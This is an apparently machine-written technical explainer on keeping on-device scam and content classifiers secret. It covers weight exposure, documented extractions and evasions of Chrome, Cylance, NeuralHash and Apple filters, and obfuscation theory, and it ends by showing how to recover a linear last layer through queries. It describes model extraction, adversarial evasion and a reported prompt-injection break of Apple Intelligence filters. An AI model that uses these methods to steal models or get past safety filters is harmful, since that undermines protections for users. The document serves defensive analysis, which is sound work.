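# Protecting Proprietary Classifiers on Desktop and Mobile Devices Without Trusted Hardware

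## Classifiers on user devices and why their weights are exposed

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photo or a text message, to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and features that blur nude pictures or warn of likely scams. Most classifiers for images or language are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Companies now ship many of these networks inside phone and desktop apps, where they run on the customer's hardware. Everyone who installs such an app receives a copy of the network, including people who want to resell it or learn how to fool it.

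The model owner is the company that trained the classifier and wants to keep its contents secret. The device holder is the person who controls the phone or computer the classifier runs on, and may be an ordinary customer or an attacker.

A neural network consists of a structure and weights. The structure is the list of operations the network performs and the way each one feeds the next. The weights are the learned numbers those operations use. In the simplest possible network, the input is a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ. The program multiplies each by its weight, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

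s = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The result s is the score. Real image classifiers have dozens of layers and include other operations, but the weights play the same part in each. The app raises a warning when s is at least a decision threshold t. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed scams. The threshold is often stored in the app's own code, outside the network. Someone who has the structure and the weights can calculate the score for any input, and can predict every decision if they also have the threshold.

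### An invented example

As an example, a fictional company sells a phone app and a desktop app that check incoming images for scams, such as fake bank notices and forged payment receipts. All figures for the company are also fictional. Its classifier has 4 million weights, and the company stores each one as an 8-bit whole number, which can take 256 values. Eight bits make one byte, so the weights fill about 4 MB. At 32 bits per number, a common format in training, they would fill 16 MB.

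Engineers call this rounding "quantization". It matters on phones because customers have to download the weights and phones have limited memory. In Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer who works on models for phones estimates that an app can count on only about 2 GB of memory, even on a phone with 8 GB.

The company started from a public image model that already recognised everyday objects and trained it further on its own scam images. Such models are easy to find. *MobileNetV4* (2024) introduced a family of image models for phones whose weights anyone can download. One of them reached 87% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, a standard test with 1,000 categories, and took 3.8 milliseconds per image on the accelerator chip of a Pixel 8 phone.

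Adapting a public model saves a great deal of training, but it also makes an attacker's work easier. *SoK*, a survey of security research on mobile on-device AI (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack that identified the public models underlying apps' classifiers and used models closely related to those classifiers to craft misleading inputs. The attack succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps that used adapted public models.

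### One image through the app

Suppose a customer receives a picture of a letter saying that their bank account is frozen. The steps below follow the documentation for LiteRT, Google's software for running models on devices, formerly called TensorFlow Lite. LiteRT runs on Android, iOS, the web and desktop computers, so the invented company could use it in both of its apps.

1. The app carries the classifier as a model file. Google has Android developers place this file, which ends in .tflite, in the app's assets folder. According to Qualcomm, the chipmaker, it contains the model's operators, weights and biases. Apple and Meta have file formats of their own for the same purpose.
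2. A loader reads the file into memory.
3. The app converts the picture into the form the network expects, resizing it and rescaling its pixel values. The sample classifier in Google's documentation takes 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers.
4. The runtime, a software library, turns the structure into work for the hardware. It sets memory aside for inputs and outputs and sends the arithmetic to the main processor (CPU), the graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip specialised for networks. Mobile runtimes often generate fresh code on the device for the chip they find there, which by Separate Concerns' account can take over a minute for large models on Apple's NPU.
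5. The chosen processor works through the layers. Each layer produces intermediate values, which the next layer takes as its input.
6. The app reads the output. Google's sample returns 1,000 scores, one per category, while the scam classifier returns a single one. Google's *Get started with LiteRT* leaves it to the developer to map such numbers to meaningful categories. If the score is 0.93 and the company has set its threshold at 0.8, the customer sees a warning.

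By the end of this sequence, the weights have existed in the file and in working memory, and possibly also in a form rearranged for the accelerator. Protecting only the file leaves the later copies exposed. Huang and colleagues conclude that protection has to cover every form in which a device stores, loads or transforms the model.

### Why companies run classifiers locally

Running a classifier on a server keeps its weights out of customers' hands, so a company needs a reason to run it on their devices instead. The reason companies advertise most is privacy. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, meaning that only the sender and the recipient can read them, so a classifier on WhatsApp's servers could not read them. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, therefore built an optional feature called Scam Alert, which downloads a model to the phone and runs it there on messages from people outside the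 user's contacts (Meta, 2026). Starks (2026), in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*, reported its full release on 8 December 2026. Meta had earlier moved several Messenger models from its servers to phones for the same reason, including one that identifies the language of a text.

Other companies have made similar choices. Google Messages can detect and blur nude images, and Google says this happens entirely on the phone. The app uses SafetyCore, an Android service that Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* describes as common infrastructure any app can use to classify content. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes a project in Singapore by Google DeepMind and the government technology agency GovTech to catch scams in private chats with small models on the phone.

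The real product closest to the invented desktop app is the scareware blocker in Microsoft's Edge browser. Scareware is a web page that fills the screen with false virus warnings to frighten people into paying or calling a fake helpline. The blocker uses a local computer-vision model to compare full-screen pages with thousands of sample scams, without sending screenshots to the cloud. According to Microsoft, when a page matches, the browser leaves full-screen mode, stops the sound and shows a warning, which the user can override.

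Running a classifier on the device also avoids network delay. A warning about a fraudulent phone call is most useful during the call, and Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a Scam Detection feature that analyses calls on the phone and alerts the user in real time. Apple tells developers that a local model also keeps working without a network connection. Local classifiers can reduce the vendor's costs as well. Meta reports that running language identification on phones saves server and network capacity. The computation uses the customer's processor and battery instead.

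*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026), a review of 71 papers, lists heavier maintenance and limits on model size and complexity as drawbacks of running models locally. Microsoft does not turn its blocker on by default on computers with 2 GB of memory or fewer than five processor cores. These limits push companies towards small models, which are easy to steal because a 4 MB model takes only seconds to send to someone else.

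### Why the device holder can reach the weights

The model owner wants to hide the weights from the device holder, but the processor needs them to calculate a score. On an ordinary device, they have to be in memory, in a form the processor can use, while the app runs. The operating system manages that memory, and the device holder controls the operating system or can replace it. They also control the storage that holds the model file and can run other software to observe the app.

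Security researchers distinguish white-box access, the ability to read a model's weights, structure and intermediate values, from black-box access, the ability only to submit inputs and see outputs. A customer of a classifier on a server normally has black-box access, and the company can count the customer's queries and block further use. Anyone with the app installed has at least black-box access, usually with no one counting queries, and running the model locally makes white-box access feasible. Either kind of access can lead to model extraction, which is obtaining a model's weights, or a working copy of its behaviour, without the owner's consent.

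An unmodified phone prevents even its owner from reading the memory of running apps, while a desktop computer generally lets an administrator read it. The phone's restriction gives the model owner limited protection, because an attacker can instead use an old phone with its restrictions removed, an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a computer) or a desktop. Every copy of the invented company's classifier contains the same 4 million weights, so the weights in its phone app are no more secret than those in its desktop app.

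Most of the security built into phones and computers, such as screen locks and the isolation of apps from one another, protects the device holder from outsiders. An outsider has to break through these defences to read a stranger's messages or tamper with the model on a stranger's phone, but a device holder inspecting their own phone starts inside them. Huang and colleagues make this distinction when they judge how realistic published attacks are. Observing a model as it runs is practical on hardware the attacker owns and has prepared for the purpose, but it is much harder to assume that an attacker can do this on another user's device. Someone who only wants to steal the model can use their own device.

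Exposed models can still be hard to steal. The same survey calls model stealing "far from trivial" because some developers use their own encryption schemes and unusual software, and an attacker may recover only fragments that do not run. Many apps ship their models with no protection. In the others, protections make extraction slower and harder, but how much slower has to be measured.

### Encryption, obfuscation, enclaves and attestation

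The obvious response is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can restore it. This protects a model file in storage or on its way to the device. But the runtimes described above cannot calculate with encrypted weights, so the app needs the key to decrypt them before use. Huang and colleagues describe several tools that copy the model from memory once the app has decrypted it.

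Obfuscation means rewriting a program or model so that it gives the same answers but is harder to understand. A developer might rename a network's parts, hide the weights inside other code or add layers that don't affect the output. The obfuscated model still contains everything needed to compute its answers, so the protection depends on how much extra work an attacker must do.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, addresses the problem in hardware. The processor isolates an area of memory that neither the operating system nor the device holder, even with administrator rights, is supposed to be able to read. Few devices give ordinary apps an enclave that can run a classifier, and the protection has limits even where it exists. Meta, which uses TEEs in its own servers, writes that their guarantees "are not absolute" and adds further defences around them.

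Attestation is a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of what software a machine is running, which lets a remote party check that software before trusting the machine. In Scam Alert, the phone sends Meta's servers counts of how many warnings it has shown. Before sending them, it requires an attestation from the server's TEE and checks it against a public log of approved software. Here the customer's device checks the company's computer, but a model owner who wants to release weights only to trustworthy phones needs the check to run in the opposite direction, on hardware that somebody else owns.

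### Secrecy, integrity and privacy

Scam Alert also shows how easily people can confuse three goals, each of which a company can achieve without the others. Model secrecy means the device holder cannot read the weights. Model integrity means nobody has altered or swapped the model. User privacy means nobody else learns what the user's messages or pictures contain.

Meta worked hard on the second and third goals and deliberately gave up the first. Before each release, it computes a hash of every model file, a short string that changes if the file changes. An outside company, Cloudflare, signs a digest of the list of hashes, which then goes into a public log that no one can edit afterwards. The phone refuses any model whose hash doesn't match the one on the list. These checks don't hinder copying, since a stolen file has the same hash as the original. Meta publishes the weights anyway, so that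 outside researchers can confirm that the model looks only for scams.

Defensive research has focused heavily on keeping models secret. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the defences in their review address model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers concern adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, but they found no defence papers on the subject. These figures count papers rather than incidents, but they should still concern the invented company. Hiding the weights makes it harder to design an image that gets past the classifier, but a scammer with the app installed can still try altered images until the warning disappears.

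Meta's decision to publish its scam classifier suggests that such a classifier can work without being secret. Meta accepts that scammers can study the weights. It plans to extend its bug bounty programme to researchers who find systematic ways around the model, and it delivers new versions without waiting for an app update. A company that sells its classifier would lose more by publishing it, because a competitor could immediately ship the same file.

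## Deciding what has to stay secret, and from whom

Protecting a classifier costs money and can slow the app down, so a model owner first has to decide which parts are worth hiding. The most expensive asset is the training investment, meaning the labelled examples and the engineers' time. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a survey of models in Android apps, conservatively estimates this investment at $772,040, made up of $9,000 for labelling 750,000 images, $725,000 for five engineers for a year and $38,040 for storage and computing. The examples stay on the company's servers, but the weights contain much of what the company paid to learn from them.

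The app also contains the network's structure, one or more thresholds and often a list, such as banned words or hashes of known bad images. The remaining asset is knowledge of which inputs the classifier gets wrong. The company's test records contain some of these errors, and anyone with the app can find more by trying inputs.

### Who wants what

A competitor who wants to sell an equally accurate product needs the model's weights or a very close imitation of the model, which the competitor might train on the app's own answers. The competitor also needs the exact steps that prepare the input. Sun and colleagues found a malware detector whose developer had left the model readable but encrypted its more than one thousand input features. The developer assumed that nobody could reuse the model without knowing what to feed it, but the team recovered the features from the running app.

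Competitors have a clear motive to use a model without paying for it. According to the same survey, a licence for a commercial face-recognition model that works offline costs $50,000 to $200,000 a year, and the vendor can't count the devices that use the model. In 60 cases several apps shared one licence, and one licence turned up in 12 apps, so some developers were probably already using models they hadn't paid for.

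An evader wants particular inputs to get through, such as a phishing page or a forged receipt, and doesn't care how the classifier performs on anything else, so a similar model is enough to practise on. An input that gets through can also work against every customer who has the same classifier. Sun and colleagues found the same liveness-detection model, which checks that the camera is looking at a real person, in 81 apps.

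A researcher wants to know what a classifier blocks, whom it wrongly flags and how easily it fails. Finding out requires many tests, which are easier to run with the weights. A hobbyist is usually just curious. Neither wants to take the owner's customers, but both tend to publish what they find, and competitors and evaders can read it. The owner should therefore decide whether to keep each asset secret by considering the most damaging person who might end up with it.

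### Documented exposures, 2016 to 2026

Google's Chrome browser has long included a phishing filter that runs on the user's computer. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team reverse-engineered it. The filter used the same kind of formula as the simplest network described earlier, with 2,130 weighted rules, and Chrome consulted Google's servers about a page only if the page scored at least 0.5. Google had stored the features behind the rules, such as telltale words, only as hashes. Hashes can't be reversed, so the team hashed likely words and looked for matches. Within about a dozen hours they had identified 815 of the 1,009 features, which gave them 1,807 of the rules in full. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all of them got past the filter.

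Google later added a neural network that examines a screenshot of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues extracted this network too in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). Google had hashed the names of the network's 19 output categories, but the team inferred from its behaviour that 18 of them probably stood for sites that phishers often imitate, such as Amazon and Netflix. All 135 phishing pages in their test got through after small visual changes. The 2016 technique also still worked against the older filter. Two lightweight defences made the network harder to fool, and with them it caught most of the altered pages.

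In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way past the antivirus software of Cylance, which uses a neural network to sort programs into malicious and harmless. The bypass relied on knowing that the network gave too much weight to certain strings of text, so adding them to a malicious file often made the file look harmless. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a success rate of about 85% according to the researchers and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Skylight had not warned the company beforehand, according to Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Three days after publication, Cylance delivered a patch that added checks for manipulated features, strengthened the model against features that carried too much weight, and removed the ones that were easiest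 to abuse. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, still expected attackers to be able to exploit the remaining features.

A developer reconstructed Apple's NeuralHash network before Apple had put it to its announced use. The network turns an image into a hash, which Apple planned to compare with hashes of known child sexual abuse images. On 18 August 2021, less than two weeks after Apple announced the plan, the developer published the reconstruction, which was based on code hidden in iOS 14.3 (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021). Within hours, someone else had produced two different images with the same hash, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Apple replied that the exposed version was not the final one, which limits what the collision proved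 about the planned system. But Apple had already put the code on customers' phones, which the technical blog Educated Guesswork called the only really surprising part of the affair.

In August 2024, the programmer Willison (2024) quoted an instruction from Apple's files that tells a model to sort image requests into safe and unsafe, with 12 banned categories. In 2025, decrypted copies appeared online of the filters that Apple's AI features keep on the device, including phrases to avoid in generated images and suggested email replies. In the Tildes discussion *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, one reader pointed out that the Danish list banned the same groups as the American one, in translation, whereas a list written for Denmark would have had other terms. On Hacker News, a reply to the user trebligdivad noted that a list full of phrases about death left out "unalive", a slang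 word people use to get past moderation. The criticism is fair, but people who want to evade the filter can also learn from it which word to use.

Security researchers have also attacked the filters directly. In 2026, heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* reported that they had broken the rules in up to 76% of 100 trials, and that Apple, informed in October, had made changes.

AI models have also made it quicker to analyze a product's internals. In *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, Elze (2026) reports that they cut the time the consultancy TrustedSec needed to analyze five commercial security products from weeks to days. These were the firm's own tests, and Elze gives no timings for individual products. Even so, an owner should no longer count on an obscure file format to delay people for months.

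Secrecy failed in all of these cases. Attackers who give up on a classifier rarely report it, so nobody can tell from the published cases how often hiding a classifier succeeds.

### How a public base model helps an evader

The invented company built its classifier by adapting a public image model, a method known as transfer learning. The adapted model often still responds to images much as the original does, so an evader can start practising on the original before stealing anything.

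The formula for the simplest network shows why similarity is enough. The score rises and falls with z, the weighted total of the inputs. Suppose an evader can change each input number by at most a small amount ε. The best way to reduce z is to lower the inputs that have positive weights and raise those that have negative ones. The total then falls by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

To do this, the evader needs the sign of each weight but not its size. Suppose a look-alike model has the right signs for weights that make up 80% of the sum in brackets, and the wrong signs for the rest. The changes based on wrong signs raise z, so the net fall in z is 80% − 20% = 60% of the maximum.

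The bank letter in the earlier example scored 0.93 (a z of about 2.59), and the company's app warns at 0.8. An evader with the true weights could reduce z by 2.5, which would lower the score to 0.52. Using the look-alike, the evader could reduce z by only 1.5, but the score would still fall to 0.75, low enough to avoid the warning. A competitor couldn't sell the same look-alike, because its wrong signs would spoil its decisions on ordinary images.

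Tricks often carry over between networks with dozens of layers, though less predictably. The attack described earlier, which succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps, depended on this. The attackers also had to work out how each developer had adapted the public model.

Huang and colleagues describe later attacks that needed less knowledge of the target. One team assembled substitute training data by observing how apps behaved. Another recorded apps' answers and trained a substitute model on them. A third attacked classifiers in iOS apps through the same companies' Android apps, which is directly relevant to a company that ships one classifier on several platforms.

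Mobile file formats leave out the functions for calculating gradients, which measure how much the score changes with each input number and guide the strongest attacks. Attackers can now get around this omission. Two research tools, REOM and TIM, convert mobile models back into a form that supports gradients, and Miao and colleagues did the same with Chrome's network. Disguising a model's weights may not protect them either if the model is built from a public one. An attack called ArrowMatch recovered private weights of language models by comparing the disguised weights with those of the public originals.

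Huang and colleagues doubt that attacks with altered inputs are practical in most apps, because the phone's user normally chooses the classifier's input. An attacker who wants a stranger's skin-cancer app to make a mistake has to get an altered picture into it. The scam classifier lacks this protection, since the scammer makes the picture and sends it to the victim. The company could train a network from scratch so that scammers have no related public model to work from, but it would lose the saving that led it to adapt a public model, and scammers could still test their images in the app.

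### The argument for letting outsiders look

Some of the people shut out by secrecy have good reasons to inspect a classifier, especially one that scans private content or blocks what people write. After Apple announced its photo-scanning plan, New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) argued that people needed to understand how the technology worked to see why it was worrying. Outside inspection can also reveal engineering problems. The developer who rebuilt NeuralHash noticed that different iPhones produce slightly different hashes for the same image. Educated Guesswork pointed out that Apple would have to deal with this before launch because its system needed exact matches.

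Hidden rules can also be arbitrary. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) examined Apple's filter for product engravings and found no public document setting out its rules. Journalists had already reported that the filter rejected common obscenities on AirTags but accepted "NAZI".

Some people want to know what triggered a filter because it blocked them by mistake. In the Apple developer forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer asked for error messages that identify what triggered the on-device filter, "so we are not guessing". An Apple employee apologised and said the team was working to reduce false positives. False positives are still being reported. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer working with iOS 27 describes a block on a harmless sporting name.

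Owners reply that whatever helps a critic also helps an evader, and the missing "unalive" supports them. Some people who attack classifiers for a living also side with the owners. Liang and colleagues advise developers to prevent adversaries, as far as possible, from inferring anything about a classifier. They note that common defences against evasion assume that the model is secret or that its owner can update it quickly. Both teams that broke Chrome's filters withheld sensitive details of their methods.

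Elze answers that vendors who refuse to sell security products to researchers slow down independent labs without stopping attackers, who get copies elsewhere. Judging by the product cases, Elze has the stronger argument for anything that ships to millions of devices. Evaders beat the Chrome filters despite the hashing, and Cylance's customers were safer once the company knew about the flaw, although they would have been safer still if Skylight had told the company privately first.

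Most of what critics ask for doesn't require the weights. A company can publish the categories it blocks, its measured error rates and a way to appeal, and can let outside researchers test the classifier under an agreement to report flaws privately. None of this gives a competitor a product to sell. Word lists are harder because critics and evaders both want to read the list itself. An owner who keeps a list secret should at least tell people which category of rule blocked them.

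### Expected losses for the invented company

Not every company has thought about what a leak would cost. When Sun and colleagues warned 12 vendors about leaked models, five replied, and one of those had been unaware of the possible impact. Even a rough estimate helps, and the owner can make one by multiplying the chance of a damaging exposure in a year by the loss it would cause. The owner stands to lose future sales, so Sun and colleagues' $772,040 would be the wrong figure for the loss. It is what a thief saves, and the owner has already spent it.

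All figures below are invented, including the chances, and rest on these assumptions:

- The company earns $2 million a year from its apps. A competitor with an equally accurate classifier would take 10% of that, or $200,000 a year.
- The company releases a substantially better classifier every 12 months, after which a stolen copy is out of date. Its training images stay useful for three years.
- An evasion trick in circulation costs $5,000 a week in refunds and cancellations.
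- The app also carries a list of scam phrases to look for in pictures. The company can replace the list in one week, but needs four weeks to correct the classifier and deliver it.

| Asset | Main adversary | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Secrecy required |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Training images and labels | Competitor | 1% | $600,000 | $6,000 | 3 years |
| Weights | Competitor | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 | 12 months |
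| Structure | Evader | Already public | $0 | $0 | None |
| Scam-phrase list | Evader | 60% | $5,000 | $3,000 | 1 week |
| Threshold | Evader | 90% | $500 | $450 | None |
| Knowledge of errors | Evader | 80% | $20,000 | $16,000 | 4 weeks |

The training images are unlikely to be exposed because they never leave the company's servers. The threshold is hardly worth protecting, since a scammer can see whether the warning appears. The last row covers evasion of the classifier by any method, whether stolen weights, a look-alike classifier, or trial and error. The company can keep its own record of missed scams private for four weeks, but it cannot stop anyone from finding the same mistakes in the app.

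The table also shows the most that protection could be worth. A measure that halves the chance of weight theft saves $10,000 a year. If the company could correct its classifier in one week instead of four, an evasion trick would cost it $5,000 instead of $20,000, and the expected loss would fall by $12,000. Faster updates are therefore worth slightly more to this company than disguising the weights fairly well, but vendors often find them hard to achieve. According to Elze, a security vendor's fix takes weeks or quarters to reach every customer, while attackers use a new finding within days.

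The expected annual loss from stolen weights depends heavily on the guessed chance that a competitor will steal them. It is $4,000 at a 2% chance and $60,000 at 30%. A company that licenses its model to other developers should use a higher figure, because a thief can use the stolen model instead of paying for a licence. Legal action may deter an established competitor but will rarely deter an anonymous scammer.

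Both the phone app and the desktop app must keep the weights secret for 12 months from the day of release.

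## What leaks even if the obfuscation is perfect

A classifier must be decrypted before it can run, but it can run while obfuscated, so obfuscation seems like the natural way to keep its weights secret on ordinary hardware. Before comparing products, a company should know what the best possible obfuscator could do. Cryptographers have worked on this question since 2001, and their answer depends partly on how much a device holder can learn just by using the classifier, without understanding its code.

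### The virtual black box

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 conference paper) sets three conditions for an ideal obfuscator. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original. It may be larger and slower, but only polynomially (its size may be squared, for example, but not doubled for every extra bit of input). It must also act as a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone can efficiently work out from the obfuscated program could also be worked out by submitting inputs to the original and looking at the outputs.

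To make the last condition exact, let A be any efficient attacker who receives the obfuscated program O(P) and answers a yes-or-no question about P. There must then be an efficient simulator S that knows only the size of P, can only query P, and answers "yes" almost equally often:

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε

Here ε must shrink faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the program grows. White-box access to an ideally obfuscated classifier would give an attacker no more than black-box access does.

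Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses programs that leak information when someone runs them on their own code. It starts with two random strings, α and β, each k bits long. Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros for any other input. Program D takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. A single program F combines C and D, with a switch that selects between them.

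Anyone who holds a copy of F, however scrambled, can feed the working copy of C inside it to D, and D returns 1. For a dummy program in which C always returns zeros, the same test almost always returns 0, so the holder can tell the two programs apart. Someone who can only query F would have to guess α to do this. If k is 128, each guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, so no feasible number of queries would distinguish F from the dummy.

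If programs have a fixed input length, the obfuscated C may be too big to fit into D. Barak and colleagues solve this with pseudorandom functions, a standard cryptographic tool. They also built programs that leak much more, because anyone with any working equivalent can quickly reconstruct the entire original source code. Obfuscation still fails if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or the obfuscated program is allowed to make occasional mistakes.

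### What the proof means for an ordinary classifier

The proof rules out a universal obfuscator, but it doesn't show that every obfuscated program leaks its secrets. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". A scam classifier takes pictures as input, not programs, and contains nothing like D.

Still, under widely believed assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, the result extends to some neural networks, because the counterexample also works for threshold circuits of fixed depth. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough, as the simplest classifier does once the app has compared its score with the threshold. Networks of modest depth can therefore compute unobfuscatable functions. No obfuscator can work for all networks, though one might work for all the networks that companies actually train.

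Barak and colleagues also point out that ideal obfuscation is easy for any function that people can reconstruct exactly by querying it. The owner can publish the program in plain form and still satisfy the definition, since readers learn nothing that they couldn't have learned from queries. Ideal obfuscation therefore gives these functions no protection, and some real classifiers are among them.

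### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Because the ideal is impossible to achieve in general, Barak and colleagues proposed weaker goals, including indistinguishability obfuscation, which has become central to cryptography. It requires that if two programs, written as circuits of the same size, give the same output for every input, no efficient attacker can tell an obfuscated copy of one from an obfuscated copy of the other. Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, present this as one way to formalise the old hope of a "one-way compiler" that turns a program into an incomprehensible equivalent.

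Early constructions relied on assumptions that their designers had made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, gave the first construction based on four assumptions that cryptographers already used for other things:

- **SXDH.** This concerns two groups, in practice built from elliptic curves, with a map that combines an element of each. Given gˣ and gʸ from either group, nobody can efficiently tell gˣʸ from a random element.
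- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Many linear equations in secret numbers, each with a small error added, look random.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over a large field.** The equations are similar, but most of them are exact and a small fraction are completely wrong.
- **A local pseudorandom generator.** Some function stretches n random bits into a longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

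Each assumption has to hold with "subexponential" security, meaning that an attacker gains almost nothing even with a running time of 2^(λᶜ). Here λ is the security parameter (roughly, the key length) and c is some constant above zero, which may be small.

Jain and colleagues prove that an obfuscator exists and runs in polynomial time, but their paper contains no implementation, so a company has nothing to deploy and no measured running time or file size to plan around. The construction works on circuits of logic gates, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes roughly 300 gates. Even if the invented company's network used each of its 4 million weights only once per image, it would need more than a billion gates, and image networks use most weights many times. The first implementation of an earlier scheme, which Apon, Huang and colleagues described in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*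 (2014), handled only tiny programs, such as one that recognises a single short string. This kind of obfuscation is still impractical for a classifier on a phone.

### Do the October 2026 algorithms break the assumptions?

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. It held that every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs only about

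2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

and it works for conditions on any fixed number of variables.

The new algorithm applies directly to the local pseudorandom generator. Each output bit sets a condition on a fixed number of seed bits, so finding the n-bit seed is exactly the kind of problem the algorithm solves. For large enough n, an attacker can now find the seed faster than by trying all 2ⁿ possibilities. But the obfuscation theorem only needs the generator to resist attacks that take time 2^(nᶜ) for some c, which could be 0.1. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, observe that the new exponent is n^(1−o(1)), which eventually exceeds n^0.9, n^0.99 and every other fixed power below 1. The algorithm is therefore far too slow to break the generator assumption.

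The gain over exhaustive search also grows very slowly. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives a slightly better exponent of n/√log n for problems whose number of conditions is proportional to n. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant factor, √log n is 4 when n is 65,536 and doesn't reach 8 until n is 2⁶⁴.

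SXDH faces a more direct challenge, because an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms (find x from gˣ) can break it. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that in late October a team in Bochum published an algorithm that does this for elliptic curves over a b-bit prime field in expected time 2^(O(b/(log b)^¼)). The best general methods before it took exponential time. This exponent also exceeds every fixed power of b below 1, so the algorithm does not break SXDH in the form the theorem uses. The curves used for SXDH already had a known subexponential weakness, because the map between the groups lets an attacker move the problem into an ordinary finite field, where faster algorithms have existed for decades.

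The new algorithms do not yet threaten keys of practical length either. Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), applied the steps of a related algorithm from Zhejiang University to P-256, a widely used curve. A single step would take far more computation than the entire established attack, so Kanno saw no reason to lower the usual estimate of about 128 bits of security.

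A problem related to LPN became slightly easier to solve in October. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies noisy equations over single bits, each involving only k of the n unknowns. With k = 5 and an error rate of n^(−0.8), its method needs somewhat more than n^1.6 equations, while the previous method needed more than n^1.8. The method doesn't carry over directly to the version of LPN that Jain and colleagues assume, in which every equation involves all the unknowns and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. None of these results is aimed at LWE.

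### Why equivalent programs do not hide weights

Even if indistinguishability obfuscation added no overhead and the company could apply it tomorrow, its guarantee would not cover what the company wants to hide.

Many networks pass each unit's total z through the function max(0, z), known as ReLU. Doubling every weight that leads into such a unit and halving every weight that leads out of it doesn't change any of the network's answers, and neither does swapping two units in the same layer along with their connections. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides which of these equivalent versions the company started from, but a competitor has no need to know, because every version classifies images equally well.

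An obfuscator can meet the definition perfectly and still reveal every weight of a linear classifier. It could take any program that computes a linear function, work out the weights and bias, and print them in a standard layout. Two equivalent programs would produce the same printout, so nobody could tell which one it came from, as the definition requires.

Indistinguishability obfuscation could still protect a network's weights. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007) that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator hides at least as much as any other rewriting of the program to the same size could. If some version of the network that size conceals its weights, the obfuscated version does too. This would be the best protection software could give, but nobody has shown that such a version exists for a typical trained classifier, and any version would still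 reveal whatever can be learned from its outputs.

### Recovering a linear classifier from its scores

Take a classifier with two inputs, f(x) = w·x + b, or w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b written out. The device holder can't read the code but can run it, and tries three inputs:

- f(0, 0) = −1. Both weights drop out, so b = −1.
- f(1, 0) = 1. This is w₁ + b, so w₁ = 2.
- f(0, 1) = 2. This is w₂ + b, so w₂ = 3.

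The device holder now has the whole classifier, w = (2, 3) and b = −1. The holder can check this with a fourth query, since f(1, 1) should be 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If the app returns a score s between 0 and 1, as in the formula at the start, the holder first converts each score back to z with z = ln(s / (1 − s)).

With d inputs there are d weights and one bias. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, as long as none of the equations follows from the others. The input values needn't be zeros and ones, but (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would not work, because the second input is always 0 and w₂ can't be determined.

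This matters for real image classifiers because developers often use transfer learning, keeping a public base model unchanged and training only a new last layer. The base turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer is a linear classifier of those features. If the base produces 1,280 features, the secret part has 1,280 weights and one bias. The attacker runs the public base on their own computer to get the features of 1,281 varied pictures, runs the app on the same pictures to get the scores, and solves the resulting equations for the weights and bias. At 10 milliseconds per image, the queries take about 13 seconds. No obfuscation of the last layer can prevent this, because the attacker never looks at its code.

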